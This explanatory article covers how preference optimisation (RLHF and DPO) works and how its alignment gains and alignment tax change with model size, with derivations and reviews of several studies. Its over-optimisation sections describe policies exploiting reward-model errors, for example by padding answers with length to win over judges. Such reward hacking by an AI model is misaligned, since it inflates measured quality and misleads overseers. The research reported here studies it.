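# Does preference optimisation work for small language models? How alignment gains change with parameter count

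## How preference optimisation works and how its gains are measured

Preference optimisation is a stage in training a language model. A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by picking tokens one after another. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark the better answer in each pair, and train the model to make the better answers more likely relative to the worse ones. They do this to make the model more useful in conversation and less likely to produce harmful text. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method from 2023.

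A language model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable weights inside the network, and "small" here means up to about seven billion. Models of this size fit on a laptop, and the smallest fit on a phone. It is unclear whether preference optimisation helps them as much as it helps larger models, and the evidence is hard to interpret because experimenters have measured the gain in several ways.

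### The three training stages

A language model is first pretrained to predict each next token in a very large body of text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with eight billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. A pretrained model can continue a passage but often fails to answer a question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example answers. Preference optimisation starts from the SFT checkpoint, the copy of the weights saved after fine-tuning.

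The last stage, DPO, is short. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family using SFT on 1.94 million example conversations, then DPO on 258,622 preference pairs. SFT took about 30,000 update steps. DPO took about 2,000, with much smaller steps, so the models already had most of their final abilities before DPO began.

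*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. A preference pair also includes an answer to avoid, while an SFT example has only an answer to copy. In most current DPO work, a stronger model supplies the labels instead of people, according to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on post-training.

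### The Bradley–Terry model and the RLHF objective

RLHF and DPO share a statistical model of choice. Suppose every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards split the vote. A lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters: adding ten to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences where they were.

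RLHF uses this model in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Then they train the language model itself, now called the policy and written $\pi$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

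Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT checkpoint. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grows as the policy moves away from the reference, and beta sets its weight. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring replies.

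In the second step, the policy has to generate new answers throughout training, and the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs another network to estimate how well the policy is doing. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists this overhead among the reasons for DPO's popularity.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

DPO removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the same objective, which for a single prompt rearranges to

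$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by a factor that rises with the reward. These products do not add up to one, so they do not yet form a probability distribution. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and gives

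$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective now equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

A smaller beta shifts the optimal policy further towards higher-reward answers. If the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers whose rewards differ by one, the odds of the optimal policy choosing the better answer over the other are 2.7 to 1 when beta is 1, and about 22,000 to 1 when beta is 0.1.

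Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it runs over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and the awkward term is the same for every answer to a prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, the term cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and asking for the weights that make the observed preferences most probable yields the DPO loss:

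$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $h(y)$ is the answer's log-ratio, which measures how much more or less likely the answer has become since training began. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this way of writing the reward can express any pattern of preferences the Bradley–Terry model allows. However, the derivation assumes that the policy can match $\pi^*$ exactly, which a network with few parameters may be unable to do. They first tested DPO on models with up to six billion parameters, a size that now counts as small.

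### What the gradient does to each answer

Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. For DPO that gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the two log-ratios times beta. The bracket on the right pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down. The factor in front of it is a weight between zero and one, large when the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round and small once it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could wreck the model's output altogether.

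In one example pair, beta is 0.1. After some training, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3, which makes it a twentieth as likely. The gap between the log-ratios is 5, and multiplying it by beta gives a scaled margin of 0.5. The modelled probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is therefore $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$. The table compares this case with three others.

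| State of the pair | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Scaled margin | Modelled preference | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Worked example | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Both answers less likely | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Pair ranked wrongly | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

In the third row, the chosen answer's probability has fallen by almost two thirds, yet the loss is the same as in the worked example because only the gap enters the formula. This happens in practice. Lambert uses a DPO run on Olmo 1B, an open model with one billion parameters, to illustrate how the margin can widen while the chosen answers become less probable. The lost probability must go to other answers, which may include ones that appear in no pair.

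Beta also determines how far the policy must move from the reference model to reach a given modelled preference. A preference of 90% requires a scaled margin of about 2.2, which takes a log-ratio gap of 22 at a beta of 0.1 and 220 at a beta of 0.01. Because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, a gap of 22 between two 200-token answers needs an average shift of only 0.055 per token in each. A smaller beta therefore allows a larger departure from the reference model. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preference pairs and beta fix the distance of the optimum in advance, whereas reinforcement learning can adjust as new answers come in. The learning rate and the stopping point determine how much of that distance a real run covers.

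### What limited capacity means

Capacity is how much a model can represent, and parameter count is the usual stand-in for it. Morris and colleagues trained networks on random token sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memorising. The amount memorised rose with the size of the dataset until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used synthetic facts and estimated 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. The capacity estimates that Morris and colleagues tabulate come from networks with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters, so applying the 3.6-bit figure to larger models is an extrapolation. If it holds, a model with half a billion parameters can store about 1.8 billion bits, and one with seven billion can store about 25 billion.

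By comparison, preference labels contain very little information. A label marking the better of two answers carries at most one bit, so the labels in the dataset Mahadik and colleagues used total fewer than 260,000 bits. Storage capacity is therefore very unlikely to be the limit, even for a very small model. If small models do struggle, it is more likely because they don't represent the differences between good and bad answers, or can't reliably produce the good ones.

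Parameter count also doesn't capture what a model was trained on. A large model will not learn a fact that appears too rarely in its training data, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work in which the number of facts a model holds depends on the number of passes through the data as well as on size. Two models of equal size can therefore differ greatly before preference training begins. For the reinforcement learning experiments on mathematics in *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines chose a Llama model from Meta over Qwen because Qwen's pretraining data already raises its maths scores, which makes it hard to tell what the later training added. A comparison across sizes is cleanest within one model family, though even there the developers may have trained the sizes differently.

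A separate limit applies when developers do not update all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is far smaller than $d or k$, and the scale $\alpha$ is fixed. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has 4.2 million weights; at rank 16, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead, or 1.6% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the policy is identical to the reference model at the start of training. Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable weights for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, by a factor of 10,000.

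A seven-billion-parameter model with a LoRA adapter keeps everything from pretraining, but it can learn from the preference pairs only through the adapter, which limits how much it can change. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-sequence test on adapters and found that they store 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when all the weights of the same 2.2-million-parameter model were trained. At equal size, adapters on the MLP layers, which process each token position separately, held about 50% more per parameter than adapters on the attention layers, which move information between positions. On Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, they held more than four times as much.

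Whether this limit matters depends on the amount of data. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium SFT datasets, provided it was applied to all the layers, but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. None of these runs used DPO, so the result applies to it only by analogy, but the analogy is reasonable because preference labels carry little information. An experiment that holds the rank constant as the model grows also changes the adapter's size relative to the model. At rank 16, the adapter for a square matrix of width 1,024 has 3.1% as many parameters as the matrix itself, and the adapter for one of width 4,096 has 0.8%, although the second adapter is four times as large in absolute terms.

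### Four measures of gain

The simplest measure of improvement is the model's score on a benchmark, a fixed test, after preference optimisation minus its score before. The difference is how many more questions out of a hundred the model now gets right. It does not account for the starting score, even though a model that already scores 95 can gain at most five points.

A second measure corrects for the starting point. Headroom is the distance between the starting score and the best possible one, and the share of headroom closed is

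$$\frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{max}} - s_{\text{before}}}.$$

On a test scored out of 100, this is the fraction of the model's errors that training removed. The two measures can give opposite results, as these invented scores for three models show.

| Parameters | Before | After | Points gained | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 30 | 42 | 12 | 17% |
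| 1.5 billion | 50 | 60 | 10 | 20% |
| 7 billion | 80 | 86 | 6 | 30% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the gain in points halves, but the share of headroom closed nearly doubles. Both descriptions are correct, so a paper can support either conclusion by reporting only one of them. The headroom figure is also sensitive to the assumed maximum score when a model already scores close to it. Many benchmarks contain faulty questions, so the best attainable score may be lower than the nominal maximum. If it were 90 in this example, the share closed by the largest model would rise from 30% to 60%, while that of the smallest would rise only from 17% to 20%.

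Open-ended conversation has no answer key, so researchers use a third measure, the win rate. A judge, usually another language model, sees the answers of two models to the same prompt and picks one. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, put the results of many such contests on one scale. A lead of $\Delta$ Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}},$$

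which is the Bradley–Terry model again in different units: 174 Elo points equal one unit of reward. For the Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, Mahadik and colleagues report a DPO gain of 176 Elo points over its SFT checkpoint, or a win rate of 73.3%. The distance between their best and worst DPO settings for that model was about 295 points, or 84.5%, which puts the worst well below the checkpoint it started from.

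A win rate depends on the opponent. In the same experiments, each model's opponent on two chat tests, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, was its own SFT checkpoint. On AlpacaEval 2.0 the opponent was GPT-4, and the Elo scores came from contests against a pool of models from LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. Comparing a model with its own checkpoint isolates what the preference stage added, but that checkpoint is stronger for larger models, so equal win rates at two sizes do not mean equally good answers. A fixed strong opponent can make a small model's gains look negligible. A rise from 2% to 5% against GPT-4 is about 165 points on the Elo scale, the same as going from 50% to 72% against an opponent that started out equal. Judges also have biases, such as favouring longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate by learning to write more.

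The fourth measure is performance on abilities the preference pairs were not meant to train. A model may get better at conversation but worse at mathematics, a loss known as an alignment tax. To check for this, Mahadik and colleagues tracked seven fixed tests, including school mathematics, commonsense reasoning and truthfulness. They found a trade-off at four billion parameters, where the learning rate that gave the best chat scores was a fifth of the one that gave the best scores on the fixed tests.

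## Reinforcement learning from human feedback at different model sizes

In the early 2020s, researchers began applying alignment training to the same kind of model at several sizes, and their results seem to disagree. At Anthropic, small models lost general ability during alignment training, while large ones kept it or gained a little. Groups at OpenAI and Tsinghua University found that larger models benefited less from RLHF than smaller ones. Much of the disagreement arises because Anthropic's best-known result concerns abilities that the training did not target, while the other two groups measured improvement in what it did target.

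### A prompt that hurt small models and helped large ones

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used seven models of 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. All seven had the same width-to-depth ratio and had trained on 400 billion tokens of the same mixture of text, so differences between them are unusually easy to attribute to size.

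Their first test of alignment used a long prompt instead of preference optimisation. The prompt, placed before each question, contained 14 invented conversations (about 4,600 words) in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. A language model tends to continue in the style of the preceding text, so the prompt alone makes it behave more like an assistant. To look for an alignment tax, they compared scores on ordinary tests with and without the prompt.

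On two tests of Python programming, HumanEval and QuixBugs, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, and the 13-billion and 52-billion models did noticeably better. Askell and colleagues suggest that the prompt confused the small models. That is plausible, since 4,600 words of chat are a distraction from a coding problem unless the model can work out which parts matter. On Lambada, where the model has to supply a missing word, the prompt slightly lowered scores for models of every size, with no clear trend. Changing the format of the questions affected Lambada scores far more than the prompt did.

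The benefits of the prompt also grew with model size. When models continued a toxic passage, the prompt reduced the toxicity of their output most in the largest models. In about 6,000 head-to-head comparisons, contractors' ratings of the prompted models rose steadily with the logarithm of size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues attribute the plateau to the contractors, who had only brief instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. If that is right, human win rates can understate improvements in strong models because the judges don't notice them.

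### Taxes below ten billion parameters, bonuses above

A few months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran full RLHF on the same range of sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one. In separate conversations they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Most of the experiments used about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Before RLHF, the models were trained through context distillation to make the same predictions without the 2021 prompt as they made with it. They had no SFT on example answers. PPO then trained them against a reward model, with a KL penalty so weak (a weight of 0.001) that Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.

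To check whether RLHF weakened other abilities, Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, commonsense and reading. When the prompt contained only the question, RLHF lowered the average for small models and raised it for the 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models. They call the losses in small models "severe" and put the change from loss to gain at about ten billion parameters. They also warn that studying only small models would have led to the wrong conclusion about large ones.

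When the prompt included a few solved examples, however, the two largest models scored about the same after RLHF as before. This suggests that RLHF mainly taught them to recognise what a question was asking for, which the solved examples already show. Results on HumanEval, a programming test, point to the same conclusion. RLHF lowered the scores of small code models and raised those of large ones, but giving the original 52-billion-parameter code model a couple of code examples in the prompt worked slightly better than RLHF.

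The small models learned the preferences. Crowdworkers preferred the RLHF versions to the distilled ones even for models more than fifty times smaller than the largest. The Elo ratings of the two versions form roughly parallel lines when plotted against model size, so RLHF added about as many Elo points to a small model as to a large one. However, the small models got worse at tasks other than the one they were trained on.

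Parts of the design put small models at a disadvantage. Almost all the comparisons were between replies written by 52-billion-parameter models. A small policy writes quite different text, which the reward model has rarely seen, and Bai and colleagues found the small models' training runs harder to keep stable. Because of this instability, they had to stop some runs early and left the three-billion-parameter code model out of the programming results. Their multiple-choice format, which lists the options in the question, also tends to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores. They caution that this exaggerates how suddenly ability appears as models get larger.

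The ten-billion threshold also comes from models of that period. Anthropic's seven models were each trained on 400 billion tokens, whereas the eight-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on 15 trillion, nearly forty times as many. A current model of that size starts preference training with much more knowledge and skill than a 2022 model did. A 2026 comparison of eight training methods found little change in general abilities at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

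### InstructGPT and the tax at 175 billion parameters

The best-known evidence in favour of aligning small models comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to produce the InstructGPT assistants. Contractors wrote example answers for SFT and ranked model outputs to train the reward model. PPO then optimised each policy against a reward model with six billion parameters, because reward models with 175 billion were sometimes unstable.

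On prompts from OpenAI's customers, people preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Alignment training can therefore outweigh a hundredfold difference in size, at least for following instructions. But the larger model had no training in following instructions, while the smaller one had been through SFT as well as RLHF. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter model the same way, people preferred it to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. The comparison between the small InstructGPT model and the original GPT-3 shows that a small model can gain a great deal from this training, but not whether it gains more or less than a large one.

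InstructGPT also had an alignment tax, but it changed with model size in the opposite direction from Anthropic's. The table shows the change in score relative to the original GPT-3 of the same size, on five tests scored out of 100, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Test | PPO, 1.3B | PPO, 6B | PPO, 175B | PPO with pretraining text, 1.3B | PPO with pretraining text, 6B | PPO with pretraining text, 175B |
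|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | −4.2 | −2.7 | −3.8 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +2.6 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | −3.1 | −0.6 | −8.0 | +2.9 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | −6.6 | −11.2 | −20.6 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −4.5 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | −3.0 | −7.6 | −14.5 | −3.0 | −9.3 | −12.3 |
| Translation from French to English | −10.8 | −9.8 | −14.8 | −4.9 | −4.6 | −4.6 |

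With ordinary PPO, the 175-billion-parameter model's scores fell the most on four of the five tests. On SQuAD, its score fell to slightly below that of the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Larger models can lose more points because they start with higher scores, but this does not explain the whole pattern, since on DROP the largest model lost 52% of its original score and the smallest lost 17%. But the 175-billion-parameter model gained 14 points on RTE, which tests whether one statement follows from another.

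The right-hand columns show a remedy. Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the usual RLHF objective, which rewards the policy for assigning high probability to pretraining text:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big].$$

The result is an early hybrid objective, a training loss that adds a supervised term to a preference term. A weight of $\gamma = 27.8$ on the supervised term worked well at all three sizes. At 175 billion parameters, the extra term reduced the drop in score on every test and turned the drop on HellaSwag into a gain. Raising the KL penalty instead, to a hundred times its default value at 1.3 billion parameters, did not restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward.

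The pretraining term may have reduced truthfulness gains more in the smallest model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, ordinary PPO raised the share of answers automatically rated truthful and informative from 19% to 52% at 1.3 billion parameters, but PPO with the pretraining term raised it to only 29%. At 175 billion parameters, ordinary PPO raised the share from 25% to 75%, and PPO with the pretraining term raised it to 69%. Limited capacity might well make it harder for a model to satisfy both training goals at once, but these results come from a single model at each size, and other versions of the test question gave different patterns.

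### Over-optimisation and the size of the reward model

Every RLHF policy trains against an imperfect reward model. If training continues for long enough, the policy starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the measured reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. This is over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the reward model's training data, a policy can raise its score by writing longer answers even after the extra length has stopped being useful.

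Larger reward models make fewer mistakes, but the improvement is slow. Bai and colleagues found that ranking accuracy on their helpfulness data, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher, followed

$$A \approx 72 + 1.5 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000} + 0.7 \log\frac{N}{10^{11}},$$

where $A$ is the accuracy in percent, $D$ the number of comparisons and $N$ the number of parameters. If the logarithms are natural ones, then with 80,000 comparisons the formula gives about 66% at 13 million parameters, 69% at 810 million and 71.5% at 52 billion. Guessing would give 50%. A model 4,000 times larger therefore gets about six more pairs right in every hundred. Doubling the data is worth as much as making the model 4.4 times larger. The labels are noisy, which probably limits how high accuracy can go: Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63%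 of the time. The smooth trend also does not hold everywhere. On a dataset of summaries, accuracy changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

Small reward models were also worse at balancing helpfulness and harmlessness. When Bai and colleagues multiplied the weight on the harmlessness data by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one.

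To see over-optimisation directly, they split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other as an independent check. With 52-billion-parameter reward models, the two scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the score the policy was optimising rose above the independent one. In a second set of runs, they trained each policy against a reward model of its own size. The policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

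OpenAI later measured the effect more precisely in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting human judgements for hundreds of checkpoints would have been too expensive, so the researchers used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

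With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

(This $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the beta in DPO.) The curve rises and then falls, and setting its slope to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold reward is $\beta d^*$. As the proxy grew, $\alpha$ stayed about the same and $\beta$ shrank. Even a small reduction in $\beta$ has a large effect. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ falls from 0.30 to 0.25, the peak moves from a distance of about 10 to about 20, and its height rises from 3.1 to 5.0. With a larger reward model, a policy can therefore move further from its starting point before the gold reward starts to fall, and it reaches a higher gold reward.

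### Smaller gains for larger policies

Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the policy. They trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter proxy, and then against a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy began with a higher gold reward and gained less before reaching its peak. Its smaller gain probably reflects its better start, but there is no way to express the gains as a share of the possible improvement because the gold reward has no maximum.

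The larger policy did not over-optimise the proxy any more than the smaller one. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Gao and colleagues had thought that the larger policy might over-optimise substantially faster.

Gao and colleagues tentatively explain this result using the formula for the best policy in RLHF, which reweights the reference model's probabilities by the reward. A larger policy improves those probabilities because it imitates the human examples from SFT more accurately, but the reweighting comes from the reward model and stays the same. On this view, a larger policy is better before RLHF starts but doesn't gain more from it. The study tested only two policy sizes, with mostly default PPO settings, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed trends.

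Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found the same decline at larger sizes. They trained GLM policies with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. Their reward models learned from preference pairs for conversation and from right-or-wrong labels for mathematics and code, so the training was not purely preference optimisation. They measured the average gain over the SFT checkpoint on three reasoning tests: MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the gain shrank from 4.4 points for the 9-billion policy to 1.9 points for the 200-billion one. The gain also shrank as the policy grew when the reward model had 200 billion parameters.

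Larger models may have gained fewer points because they had less room to improve. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 32.3 on the three tests before RLHF, so its gain of 4.4 points closed about 6.5% of the gap to 100. The 200-billion-parameter model gained 1.9 points, which would close the same share only if it had started at about 71. That seems too high for a 2024 model on tests this hard, so it is unlikely that having less room to improve fully explains the smaller gain.

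Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model add noise to the training signal. Their results for a nine-billion-parameter policy support this, as its MATH score rose from 48.2 to 51.4 with a nine-billion-parameter reward model and to 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. A measurement by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic suggests how an inaccurate reward model could hurt large policies more than small ones, though it isn't obvious that it does. Their final reward model ranked 74% of pairs correctly when the replies came from their weakest set of models, 70% when they came from a better set and 67% when they came from the best. Good answers are harder to tell apart, and a large policy produces more of them, so it gets less useful guidance from the same reward model.

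The nine-billion-parameter policy's gains under PPO came with a small drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The SFT checkpoint scored 71.4. PPO with the 32-billion-parameter reward model lowered that to 70.4 when the policy generated four answers per prompt, and to 69.4 with sixteen. With GRPO, a variant of PPO without the separate value network, the scores were 72.0 and 71.4 respectively. GRPO improved reasoning about as much as PPO did, so Hou and colleagues could have avoided the MMLU drop by using it.

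### Over-optimisation in DPO

A model trained with DPO can over-optimise even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of beta. IPO replaces DPO's logistic function with a squared error that pulls the scaled margin towards a fixed target. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which stops widening the margin once it is large enough. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

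Under all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these curves well when the win rate replaced the gold reward. In the 6.9-billion-parameter models with a loose constraint, quality usually peaked after a quarter of the training data and then declined, so over-optimisation can begin before a model has seen every pair once.

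The one-billion-parameter model performed worst. With the same settings, it moved much further from its reference model than the larger models did and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion models both performed far better. The 6.9-billion model was the least prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none under IPO.

A toy example from the same paper shows how this can happen without a reward model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two contradictory pairs. One judge preferred the first answer to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. The DPO loss is at its minimum when the policy splits its probability evenly between those two answers. It is equally low when the policy puts almost all its probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged, because the loss depends only on the relative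 probabilities of the two answers in each pair.

This explains why DPO can go wrong at any size. To explain why small models suffer more, Rafailov and colleagues tested how well an answer's length predicted how training had changed its probability. Length was a much better predictor in the one-billion-parameter model than in the two larger models. At every size, it was also a better predictor when a strong constraint kept the model close to its reference. They propose that a model with limited capacity, or little freedom to change, relies on simple features of the data such as length. Such a model will favour long summaries even where length has nothing to do with quality.

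This result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the policy made no difference to over-optimisation, because they kept the reward model the same while changing the policy. In DPO the policy is its own reward model, since its log-ratios serve as the rewards. A smaller policy therefore means a smaller reward model, and small reward models were easier to over-optimise in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments. This is a reason for developers with a small model to use RLHF with a larger reward model, which can score responses more accurately than the small policy could.

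The Pythia results do not establish that small models gain less from DPO. Every model's summaries were compared with those in the dataset, so the one-billion-parameter model's low win rates partly reflect that it was weaker before training. It also moved further from its starting point at each value of beta, so a fair comparison would give it a larger beta or a shorter training run.

### Whether the results conflict

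The table sets the main findings next to each other.

| Experiment | Policy sizes | Quantity measured | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | 13M to 52B | Programming scores with a prompt, compared with no prompt | Loss in small models, gain at 13B and 52B |
| Bai and colleagues | 13M to 52B | Average on seven general tests, before and after RLHF | Loss in small models, gain at 13B and 52B |
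| Bai and colleagues | 13M to 52B | Human preference over the distilled model | Roughly constant gain |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | General tests after PPO, compared with GPT-3 | Largest losses mostly at 175B |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B, 6B | Gold reward gained over the SFT checkpoint | Smaller gain at 6B |
| Hou and colleagues | 9B to 200B | Reasoning points gained over the SFT checkpoint | Gain falls from 4.4 to 1.9 |
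| Rafailov and colleagues | 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B | Win rate against the dataset's summaries | Earliest over-optimisation at 1B |

The alignment tax Anthropic found in small models is compatible with the smaller gains for larger policies, because a small model can improve a lot on the rewarded task and still lose other abilities. Anthropic's small models did both, as did the nine-billion-parameter GLM model under PPO, to a lesser extent.

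The results on the alignment tax are harder to reconcile, because Anthropic found it in small models and OpenAI found it mostly in the largest. The choice of tests may be part of the reason. Most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice, while OpenAI's biggest losses came on tests that compare the model's written answer with a reference text. An assistant that has learned to give fuller answers can score lower on such tests without any loss of knowledge. TriviaQA, the one test on which Anthropic's large models lost ground, also requires a written answer. On HellaSwag, which both groups used, OpenAI's models with the pretraining term gained more at larger sizes, much as Anthropic's did. The two groups also used different data, starting checkpoints and reward models, so the cause remains uncertain. Either way, the ten-billion-parameter threshold is not a general law, and a 2026 study of small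 models describes a graded loss of capability.

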